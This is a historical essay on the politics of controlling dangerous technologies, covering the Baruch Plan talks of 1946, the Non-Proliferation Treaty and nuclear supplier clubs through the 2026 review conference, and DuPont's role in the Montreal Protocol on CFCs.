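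The UN Charter allowed each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, to veto sanctions. Baruch told the Commission on 14 June 1946 that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left too little time for debate.

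He also set the timing, which the consultants had left open. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority its full know-how for producing atomic energy, but only once the control system was working effectively and the punishments were in place. The table combines Baruch's conditions with the stages in Acheson's covering letter to the report.

| Stage | Soviet obligations | American obligations |
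|---|---|---|
| During the talks | None | Share enough theory for delegates to judge the plan |
| The Authority starts work | Disclose uranium and thorium deposits, admit surveyors, accept control of the ores | Do the same, and share most remaining scientific knowledge |
| The Authority takes over production | Leave all dangerous plants to the Authority | Transfer the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, on a schedule fixed by treaty |
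| Control is working | Remain without bombs | Stop making bombs, dispose of existing ones, hand over the remaining know-how |

On paper, the plan placed similar burdens on both countries, with larger ones on the United States, since only it had plants and bombs to give up. But the Soviet Union's main protection was secrecy about its mines, factories and scientific progress, and it would have to give up much of that near the beginning, while the United States could keep its own main protection, the bomb, until the end. Baruch left the terms for moving from one stage to the next to be set in the treaty, including who would decide that control was working.

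The ban on vetoes was also equal in form, since the United States would lose its veto along with everyone else. But the United States had little need of a veto, because most members of the Security Council usually sided with it. The consultants' plan could also work without the ban. It relied on an early warning that would let other nations respond "either alone or in concert", and a Security Council veto cannot stop a country from acting alone. The Baruch Plan's stated purpose explains the ban less well than any other part of the plan. Baruch did have an honest argument for the ban, which was that nations had tried renouncing weapons without guarantees before, and it had failed.

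### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft convention. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), a collection published in Moscow, reprints the text. The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making them at once, and destroy their stocks within three months of the convention's coming into force. Within six months, each party would pass laws to punish violators.

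This reversed Baruch's order, since the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would destroy them first and control would come later. The draft had no article on inspection. If a Soviet factory broke the rules, Soviet courts would deal with it, and if the Soviet government had ordered the violation, Washington would have no way to find out. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed meeting in July that critics had misread him and that the Security Council could still impose sanctions. But the Soviet Union could veto those. At the same meeting he said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) objected that a mere prohibition was unlikely to work and that there seemed little chance the Council would approve sanctions.

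Moscow could not have verified compliance with the convention either. The United States could have announced that it had destroyed its bombs and secretly kept a few. A government that expected to rely on the treaty would presumably have wanted to check, so the lack of a verification article suggests that Gromyko's superiors saw the draft mainly as an answer to Baruch. They may have counted on American newspapers to expose any cheating, though it would have been strange for Stalin to rely on that.

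A year later the Soviet delegation proposed inspectors who would visit mines and plants periodically, weigh and analyse materials, and make special inspections when they suspected a violation. Governments would still own the plants, and the inspectors could only recommend action to those governments and to the Security Council. Potyarkin and Kortunov complain that the Americans rejected the first Soviet draft for having no controls and then rejected the second, which had them. The complaint is partly fair, but the second draft kept the veto and was close to what Lilienthal's consultants had already dismissed as unworkable. The consultants' dismissal was perhaps too sweeping, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on inspecting plants that nations own.

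### Who moves first

Each side had asked the other to take the first serious risk. An example with invented numbers shows why neither would. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 1 to a government, compared with no agreement, and that the government loses 4 if it goes first and the other side then cheats. If *p* is the chance that the other side keeps its word, going first is worthwhile only when

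*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4,

which means that the government must be more than 80% confident. Few people in Washington or Moscow had that much confidence in the other capital in 1946.

Breaking the bargain into stages makes cooperation less risky. With ten equal steps, a government that takes the first step and is cheated loses only 0.4. If a partner who matches the first step would also match the rest, the confidence required falls to 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%. Both the consultants and Baruch wanted stages, and the General Assembly's resolution had called for them, so that each success would build trust for the next.

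But the plan's steps were not equal, and a partner that keeps its promises when that is easy may still cheat when it becomes hard. The Soviet Union also could not undo its first step. Once foreign surveyors had mapped its uranium mines, it could not make the mines' locations secret again, and the United States would still have bombs to attack them. Potyarkin and Kortunov make a milder version of this point when they say that the plan would have let the Americans gather military intelligence.

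An American first step would have been easier to reverse. Gromyko's draft required the United States to destroy its bombs but not the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and American scientists would still have known how to build more. Baruch thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, and the United States could surely have rebuilt its own sooner. But it would have had to notice the danger in time, and the draft gave it no way to do that. An early halt in American production, combined with an early, limited right of inspection in both countries, might have suited both sides, but neither delegation proposed this in 1946.

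### Bombs, cables and a vote

On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb above a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another under water. The navy had been planning the tests since before the talks opened, and the tests used up bombs instead of adding to the stock. Even so, they suggest that the United States did not expect to give up the bomb soon, because it would then have had little need to learn how well the bomb sank ships.

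The United States also kept making bombs, as its own proposal allowed. In February 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that some people were using this production as a "lever for political pressure", according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He said that the American plan aimed at a monopoly "for one country" and that the United States had wasted eight months by refusing to ban the bomb until every detail of control was ready. He argued that if nations could outlaw poison gas, they could also outlaw the bomb.

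He did not mention the Soviet programme. Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Gromyko proposed to make such work an international crime. Neither country broke a promise by continuing, because there was no treaty. Judged by conduct at home, though, the Soviet case is worse. The Americans were openly making bombs, as they had said they would until control was in place, while the Soviet government was secretly racing to build a weapon it wanted everyone to ban at once.

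Stalin's personal papers show how the Soviet position on inspection developed. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Lavrentii Beria on 12 October 1946 that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for omitting international control, and he suggested adding a point about inspection bodies within the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of arms cuts in general should be temporary and separate, while atomic inspection should be permanent.

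Molotov privately explained the change by saying that the old position was hard to defend in debate. He didn't tell Stalin that inspection would make the Soviet Union safer, so these cables aren't evidence of a change of heart. Still, the concession might have bound the country if the Americans had taken it up.

On 30 December the Commission voted on a report that included Baruch's terms. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. That margin helps to explain why Baruch had been so ready to give up the American veto, and why Gromyko insisted on keeping the Soviet one. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and in March 1947 the Council asked for a second report. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test and close to when Bush and Conant had predicted.

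### Could Stalin have said yes?

Some forty years later, in a passage that the Wilson Center quotes, Gromyko said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned work on a Soviet bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko was speaking from memory, but the Soviet crash programme supports his account. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who re-examined both governments in a 2008 book, reach a similar view. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, Stalin was convinced that the Americans meant to use the bomb against his country, and was willing to do anything to get one. If he believed that, a plan that left the Americans with their bombs while inspectors toured Soviet mines would have confirmed his fears. Even Gromyko's own draft would have required Stalin, if he complied honestly, to abandon his programme and trust the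 Americans not to rebuild their bombs.

Craig and Radchenko describe a Truman whose views were less fixed. He was at first willing to consider cooperation, then found that pursuing it would be political suicide. *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, a review of their book in Times Higher Education, adds that he had no plan for getting the international control he hoped for. This fits less well with a scheme to preserve the monopoly than with a president who let his officials draft a serious offer, handed it to a negotiator with firmer views, and was then politically unable to soften the terms.

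The consultants probably meant what they wrote. A government interested only in its monopoly could have gone on building bombs without commissioning a public report that advised giving its plants to an international body. It is harder to say whether Baruch expected a refusal. He told the Commission that his outline was a basis for discussion, yet the report it approved six months later still contained his ban on vetoes. He also made a central demand of something the consultants had left out for fear of offending Moscow, which a negotiator who badly wants a signature would not usually do. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study written partly with AI in mind, concludes that radical schemes for controlling dangerous technologies can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". In 1946 some of the plan's supporters could back it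 safely because they did not expect to have to carry it out.

Stalin would probably have refused better terms too, but that does not show that the American terms were fair. Truman could have tested him by halting bomb production during the talks. The United States would have kept its existing bombs, the Soviet Union was still years from having one, and Gromyko would have lost his best argument. If the Soviet delegation had still refused inspection, far more people would have believed that Moscow was the obstacle. Because Truman never made that offer, the record of the talks is much better evidence of Stalin's bomb program than of the terms he might have accepted.

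## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the supplier clubs

The Baruch Plan would have taken the atomic bomb away from everyone. By the end of 1964 five countries had tested one, and the United States and the Soviet Union settled for the more modest aim of stopping others from joining them. Quester's *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* describes the two as having co-written the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, when both governments deposited their ratifications. It now has 191 parties and openly sorts them into two classes with different duties, which makes it puzzling that so many countries agreed to join the lower one.

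### The bargain, article by article

Article IX defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. No country can gain the status by testing later. Under Article I, the five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states build them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire any.

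Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material in their civilian plants does not go into bombs. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. The exemption has some logic, because a country that may legally make bombs has no need to divert civilian material secretly. But inspection takes time and may expose trade secrets, and West German and Japanese companies hoped to compete with American ones in selling reactors. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors, and the other four governments eventually made similar offers. Each government decides which plants to list, so it gave up little, but the offers addressed the complaint that inspection was a commercial handicap.

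In return, the members without weapons got two promises. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that can share equipment, materials and knowledge to do so. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on the "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline or numerical targets, and no inspector checks compliance with it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that governments must bring such negotiations to a conclusion as well as hold them, but it cannot force them to.

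The remaining articles also favour the five. Article VIII requires all of them to consent to any amendment, so each can veto a change in its own status. Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice. It originally limited the treaty to 25 years, but in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons thereby gave up the threat of not renewing it, mainly in return for political promises, including one of a treaty to ban nuclear tests.

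### Collusion and the neighbours

Soviet officials said in private that the treaty was aimed at West Germany. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing recent scholarship in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN whose remark another historian, Balazs Szalontai, found in the archives: "The treaty is directed against the FRG [West Germany]." The diplomat added that if India or Pakistan got the bomb it would cause no serious international tension, whereas German nuclear weapons would bring the danger of a third world war. The Soviet government therefore wanted the treaty to hold back one particular country. It also thought that country's weapons were the most likely cause of a catastrophe, a fear that was hardly a pretext a generation after the German invasion.

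In 1956, as the United States prepared to negotiate the IAEA's founding statute, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, said the priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" nuclear weapons programmes in other countries. This was partly a plan to keep a monopoly, although the Soviet Union had already ended the American one, and many of the programmes the plan covered would have belonged to American allies.

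Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a theory on this shared interest in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They call it collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states. In their account, each superpower at first saw advantages in letting some clients get the bomb. But France became a more difficult ally for Washington once it was armed, as China did for Moscow, and both superpowers concluded that the disadvantages of nuclear-armed allies outweighed the benefits. Neither wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons alone, because it would carry the whole burden and the other could exploit its restraint.

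Nuti doubts that France and China were the main reason the superpowers cooperated. He thinks they did so because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities, which made both governments anxious to settle the German question. James Cameron, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that the superpowers used arms control, among other tools, to contain challenges to their dominance because they feared such challenges would make war between them more likely.

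A cartel of two could not have coerced more than a hundred countries, but the second half of Coe and Vaynman's argument is that it didn't need to, because most countries preferred a world in which few had the bomb. Critics who quote only the word "collusion" miss this. The same theory also includes the reply to these critics that members joined because their neighbours did. A small example with invented scores shows how the two halves fit together.

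| Score for a country that | Its neighbour has no bomb | Its neighbour has the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| stays unarmed | 0 | −4 |
| builds a bomb, if it is an ordinary country | −1 | −2 |
| builds a bomb, if it is a spoiler | 3 | −2 |

An ordinary country does best by building a bomb only if its neighbour has one. A spoiler builds a bomb either way, and its neighbour then builds one too, which leaves each with a payoff of −2. Suppose the superpowers threaten the spoiler with a penalty of 4 for building a bomb. Building one now gives it 3 − 4 = −1 at best, so it stays unarmed, its neighbour has no reason to arm, and both get 0. If only five countries in a hundred are spoilers, the superpowers need to threaten only those five.

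Even the spoiler is better off than it would have been in an arms race, although it resents the threat. The clear losers are any country that could have been the only nuclear power in its region and any country that the treaty leaves stuck at −4 because its neighbour is allowed to keep the bomb.

Some countries without nuclear weapons did not trust the treaty. The Wilson Center describes how the Soviet leaders Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin met with the Romanians in 1967 and 1968 to try to persuade them that the new nuclear order would not unduly harm fellow socialist countries. Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, refused to join the rest of the Soviet bloc in a statement on the draft treaty. West Germany did not sign until November 1969. Both countries eventually joined, and their neighbours had either joined or were protected by a superpower's nuclear weapons.

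### India's objection

The treaty put India at a disadvantage to China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, before the treaty's cut-off date, so the treaty would have confirmed China as a legal nuclear power and barred India from ever becoming one. India refused to sign. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, made the best-known version of this complaint in a 1998 essay, shortly after India had tested five nuclear devices. He called the system "nuclear apartheid" and argued that if nuclear weapons gave five countries security, nobody could explain why they would make India less safe.

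The comparison with apartheid is unfair in one respect, since India was free to stay out of the treaty and did. But Singh was right that no principle of safety justifies choosing 1 January 1967 as the cutoff. A treaty to stop the spread of weapons needs a cutoff, and any date would have favoured the states that already had them. The cutoff is easier to defend as a temporary measure, while the five nuclear powers disarm, than as a permanent one. India's own record was mixed, since it had campaigned for universal disarmament for decades while keeping open the option of building a bomb.

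India used that option on 18 May 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase was less absurd then than it is now, because both superpowers were experimenting with nuclear blasts for projects such as digging canals, and Article V of the treaty promised to share the benefits. The Soviet government did not criticize the test. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, Nuti notes, and a nuclear India might be useful against China.

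### The suppliers organise

The exporters were worried, despite Moscow's silence. Some had already formed the Zangger Committee, which worked out what equipment treaty members could export only under inspection. But France, a major supplier, had not signed the treaty. In 1975 seven exporting countries, including France, the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and they became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group is a supplier club, meaning a set of states that agree on what technology to withhold from others. Its members have no binding treaty, but they draw up common lists and conditions by consensus, and each applies them through its own export controls.

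Gheorghe (2019) explains in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* why exporters need such a club. Without a cartel to regulate transfers, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder for customers. A seller that insists on strict inspection may then lose the contract to one that doesn't. In 1975, for example, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete set of nuclear technology, including enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or for bombs. The club reduced this pressure by having all the main sellers refuse the same kinds of sales.

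Countries that wanted to buy nuclear technology saw the suppliers' club as a cartel, and pointed out that Article IV of the treaty had promised them that technology. Their complaint had some merit, because the suppliers wrote the rules without them. However, a commercial cartel restricts sales to raise its profits, whereas these suppliers were mostly giving up sales. Most details of the rules also make sense as safety measures, because the restrictions followed the danger quite closely. They were strictest for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, and much looser for ordinary power reactors.

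In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the group tightened its main condition. Apart from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, only countries that accepted inspection of *all* their nuclear activities could now buy reactors and fuel from its members. India refused, so it could buy very little.

### The exception for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to reopen nuclear trade with India. The suppliers had to waive their own rule to allow this, and did so on 6 September 2008 after heavy American pressure on Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few other reluctant members. India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. It also repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. It kept its weapons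 and did not join the treaty.

As a result, India could import uranium and reactors on terms close to those of the five, without having made the promise in Article II. Countries that had given up the bomb in exchange for civilian technology could fairly ask what they had gained by it. Critics also warned that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated tally, estimates that India has about 190 warheads and is adding more. Nobody can say how many it would have had without the waiver.

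The United States openly wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell India reactors. Nuti sees the deal as part of a longer pattern in which both superpowers prioritised non-proliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan, whose weapons programme it had been trying to stop. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said his government still objected to the programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being."

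Friendship with Washington doesn't fully explain the waiver. Israel, a closer partner, asked the suppliers for similar treatment in 2007 and did not get it. Pakistan asked too, but the network of its leading weapons scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, while India had a much better record of keeping its technology to itself. A supplier concerned only with safety could have treated India and Pakistan differently, but it would have written down the conditions and exempted any country that met them. The group instead exempted India by name, which safety concerns cannot explain, just as they could not explain the Texan truck limits.

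After India got its exemption, China built more reactors in Pakistan, saying it had promised them before joining the suppliers' group. India applied to join the group in 2016, but China has kept it out, arguing that members should belong to the treaty. That argument is correct under the rules, and it also suits Pakistan, China's ally. India had objected to the hierarchy in general, but by applying it showed that it would accept a place near the top, among the suppliers it had accused of discrimination.

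### Counting the promises

The promise in Article VI can be checked against the number of warheads. The older Soviet figures in the table are outside estimates, and all the figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| Warheads in military stockpiles (approximate) | 1968 | 1986 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29,600 | 23,300 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 9,400 | 40,200 | 4,400 |
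| Both | 39,000 | 63,500 | 8,100 |

The combined American and Soviet nuclear stockpile grew by more than 60% in the 18 years after the two countries signed a promise to end the arms race "at an early date", and all of the growth was Soviet. The American stockpile had peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), so it was already shrinking when the treaty opened for signature. By late 1989 it had fallen to 22,217, according to the department's weapons agency, NNSA. Newer American missiles were more accurate and many carried several warheads, so the smaller stockpile was not necessarily weaker.

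The world total of nuclear warheads, including retired ones, has dropped from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, though officials often credit arms control. Most of the countries without nuclear weapons had kept their promise not to acquire them from the day they joined the treaty, but Iraq and North Korea had not. The superpowers began to take their own commitment to disarmament seriously some twenty years later, when they had less use for the weapons, and they are no longer making much progress. Retired warheads are still being dismantled, but the number available for use is rising again as China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Britain add to their stockpiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

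The treaty looks much better if judged by how many countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that, unless his government's efforts succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The record of the US Senate's 1968 hearings on the treaty lists 23 countries that might become capable of building a bomb, from Australia and Sweden to Chile and Yugoslavia. Four of them did build one: India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. North Korea, which was not on the list, joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

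The treaty is not the only reason for the difference. Some countries that could have built a bomb may not have wanted one, and the forecasts of the 1960s may have been too gloomy. Japan and West Germany also had American promises of protection, and American troops stationed there made the promises believable. South Korea and Taiwan began working towards a bomb in the 1970s, but stopped mostly because of American pressure. Coe and Vaynman nevertheless conclude, unlike earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced the spread of the bomb. If they are right, the members without weapons got much of what they wanted in return for not building them, although it came more from one another's restraint than from the five nuclear-weapon states.

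### The review conference of 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and the eleventh conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the two before it had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the immediate obstacle was a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on including it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The United States replied that Iran had denied inspectors access and enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose.

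Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the conference's failure to adopt a document to a single regional dispute, the kind that also deadlocked the 2015 and 2022 conferences. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts part of the blame on the five nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Goodman better explains why the conference adopted no document, while Chatham House better explains why the document would have meant little to most members even if it had passed.

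The United States, China and Russia used the conference to criticise one another's arsenals, but according to Flatoff and Kimball, all five nuclear powers worked together to remove draft language that would have committed them to more specific steps. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened, including a successor to New START, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, criticism of the expansion of arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely. This is the kind of collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States also tried to delete support for the test-ban treaty, but the large majority of members who favour that treaty stopped it.

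Countries without nuclear weapons were angry, but for different reasons. Ireland, speaking for a group that includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said the group had shown considerable flexibility and would have expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States". Iran's delegate called the refusal of the United States, Britain, France and their protected allies to eliminate their arsenals a "manifest violation" of the treaty. South Korea, one of those allies, regretted that the document could not carry even a simple message about North Korea. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep their promises if the five did not.

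The sharpest exchange about motives was between two of the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The United States proposed that all five hold talks on arms control, since Article VI applies to all of them. China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, answered that a "certain country" with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its special responsibilities onto others, and that China had no interest. His suspicion has some basis, because a freeze would hold China at about 620 warheads against America's 3,700, a sixth of the American level. A common ceiling of 1,000, however, would let China build 380 more while the United States gave up 2,700. China's arsenal is also growing faster than any other, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), so a government that only wanted time to build would have given the same answer. China could have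 shown that its objection was to unequal terms by naming a ceiling it would accept.

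## The Montreal Protocol and the chemical makers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep weapons that the other members gave up. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, by contrast, required the rich countries that made and used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cut back first. Scientists have since confirmed that these chemicals are dangerous, and researchers have learned a good deal about the profits that chemical companies hoped to make from substitutes.

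CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled hair spray, blew bubbles into foam and cleaned circuit boards. They were cheap, non-toxic and very stable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, proposed that this stability lets CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the process, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops.

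DuPont, an American company, led the CFC industry, with more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s, as Maxwell and Briscoe report in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Its European rivals included ICI in Britain and Atochem in France. DuPont's home market shrank when American consumer-goods companies dropped CFCs from their spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned most of the remaining aerosol uses. European governments rejected that approach, so ICI and Atochem kept selling to spray makers. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the global market.

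### Two proposals, each easy at home

In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential uses of CFCs in spray cans. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, the most that factories could make. According to *ozone diplomacy* (2019), an essay in a college anthology, the Community was following its industry and the views of Britain, France and Italy. Each side wanted the world to adopt the rule it already had. The Americans had stopped using CFCs in most sprays, and the Community had frozen its members' capacity in 1980, when their plants could make much more than they were producing.

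An example with invented numbers shows what each rule would do. Country A has already banned CFCs in sprays. It makes 80 units of CFCs a year and has the factories to make 85. Country B makes 65 units a year, 30 of them for sprays, and has the factories to make 100.

| Rule | A's yearly output | B's yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (today) | 80 | 65 |
| Cap on capacity | up to 85 | up to 100 |
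| Ban on sprays | 80 | 35 |
| Cut of 50% | 40 | 32.5 |

The capacity cap would let B raise its output by 54%. If demand grew by 3% a year, B would not reach its limit for almost 15 years. A would reach its limit in about two, and B could then take A's export customers. The spray ban looks better for the ozone layer because it would cut the combined output from 145 to 115 at once, but B would make the entire cut. The ban would also leave other uses free to grow, and at 3% a year they would bring the total back to 145 in about eight years. Similarly, by the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the sprays that Americans had given up.

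Neither proposal would have protected the ozone layer for long, and a suspicious negotiator could explain each as serving its sponsor's interests. The two sides probably differed less in reality than in the example, because the collapse of the spray market had also left American companies with unused factory capacity.

By the time formal talks opened in December 1986, the US government had changed its position and decided to press for a 95% cut in world CFC production, according to ADST, which publishes the recollections of American diplomats. A cut that deep would hurt the United States. Under the 50% cut in the table, B can find 30 of its 32.5 units by giving up sprays, which the Americans had shown to be practical, while A has to take all 40 from refrigerators, foam and other uses that are harder to replace.

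The governments agreed to freeze CFCs from 1989, then cut them by 20% and later 50% by the end of the century, all measured from 1986 levels. That base year favoured Europe, because the European Community's 1986 figure still included CFCs used in aerosol sprays, which the US had already banned. A US government trying to hurt European companies would have insisted on a base year before its own ban. The Soviet Union, which wanted to protect its planned expansion, got an allowance for factories already under construction.

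The Americans still had a selfish reason to want every country bound. NRDC, an environmental group, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act on its own finding that CFCs were dangerous, and won a settlement that obliged the agency to decide on domestic limits. NRDC recalls in *Clean Air Warrior* that the Reagan administration knew American companies would be the only ones barred from using CFCs if there were no treaty. Washington was trying to keep its own firms from bearing higher costs than their rivals, more than it was trying to raise those rivals' costs, though European officials must have found the difference hard to see.

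### DuPont changes sides

DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. That summer, its chairman called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale", according to a trade magazine report cited in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace. In 1980 DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group that resisted further American rules. When the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4% in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Its scientists had found several, but they were too toxic, or too expensive to sell while CFCs were legal.

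Then in 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning each spring, much faster than anyone had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review of the evidence. They found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. In September DuPont announced that it would support international limits, although it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition while the EPA wanted ten.

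DuPont could also expect to make money. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product that too many factories could make, and their American price, adjusted for inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. Substitutes were projected to cost five to ten times as much, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. At five times the price, DuPont could lose 80% of its volume and keep the same revenue. It also expected better margins, since only a few large companies could master the chemistry.

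Customers had little reason to resist, because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a machine. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs (these figures are also invented), a tenfold price rise adds $18, or less than 4%. Under these conditions, by Salop and Scheffman's arithmetic, a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. But only governments could create a market for the substitutes, since few customers would pay five or ten times as much while CFCs were still on sale.

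DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to the timeline in Smith's *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (1998), which contradicts the popular story that the company turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. A more relevant patent covered a process for making HFC-134a, a substitute. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976 and patented the process in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth.

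In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined by 1.7% to 3% in the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Dwight Bedsole of DuPont told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may well be true, because the company had already considered them in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the new evidence only sped up a change that managers had already chosen. Their study relied partly on help from DuPont officials, who had little reason to exaggerate the role of profit.

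DuPont's priorities are easier to judge from 1990, when protecting the ozone layer conflicted with its profits. Many of the substitutes were HCFCs, which damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, and it fought environmental groups' proposal to ban them. It had a reasonable argument, since customers without a substitute might have kept using CFCs for longer. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway, and in 1991 DuPont accepted limits on the most harmful ones.

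DuPont also lost other expected gains, which shows that a company that helps to write a rule cannot always control who profits from it. Congress taxed the windfall that scarcity brought to the makers of CFCs. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvents, or changed their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

### The European suspicion

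Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, wrote in a book about the talks that some Europeans suspected American concern for ozone was cover for a commercial plan. DuPont's change of position made European producers warier, because they feared the company had made a breakthrough in substitutes, which would explain why it suddenly wanted to restrict the old product. They reluctantly accepted limits on world production, but only at levels that left room for some growth.

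It was reasonable to suspect that the US government was carrying out a plan for American industry, since DuPont had a patent, a strong research department and an expectation of beating its competitors. But DuPont had also dropped its research for several years and made only limited progress. NRDC remembers the chemical industry still fighting the phase-out that the EPA and the State Department favoured, which would be odd if the government was acting on the industry's behalf. DuPont was suspicious too, and its support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

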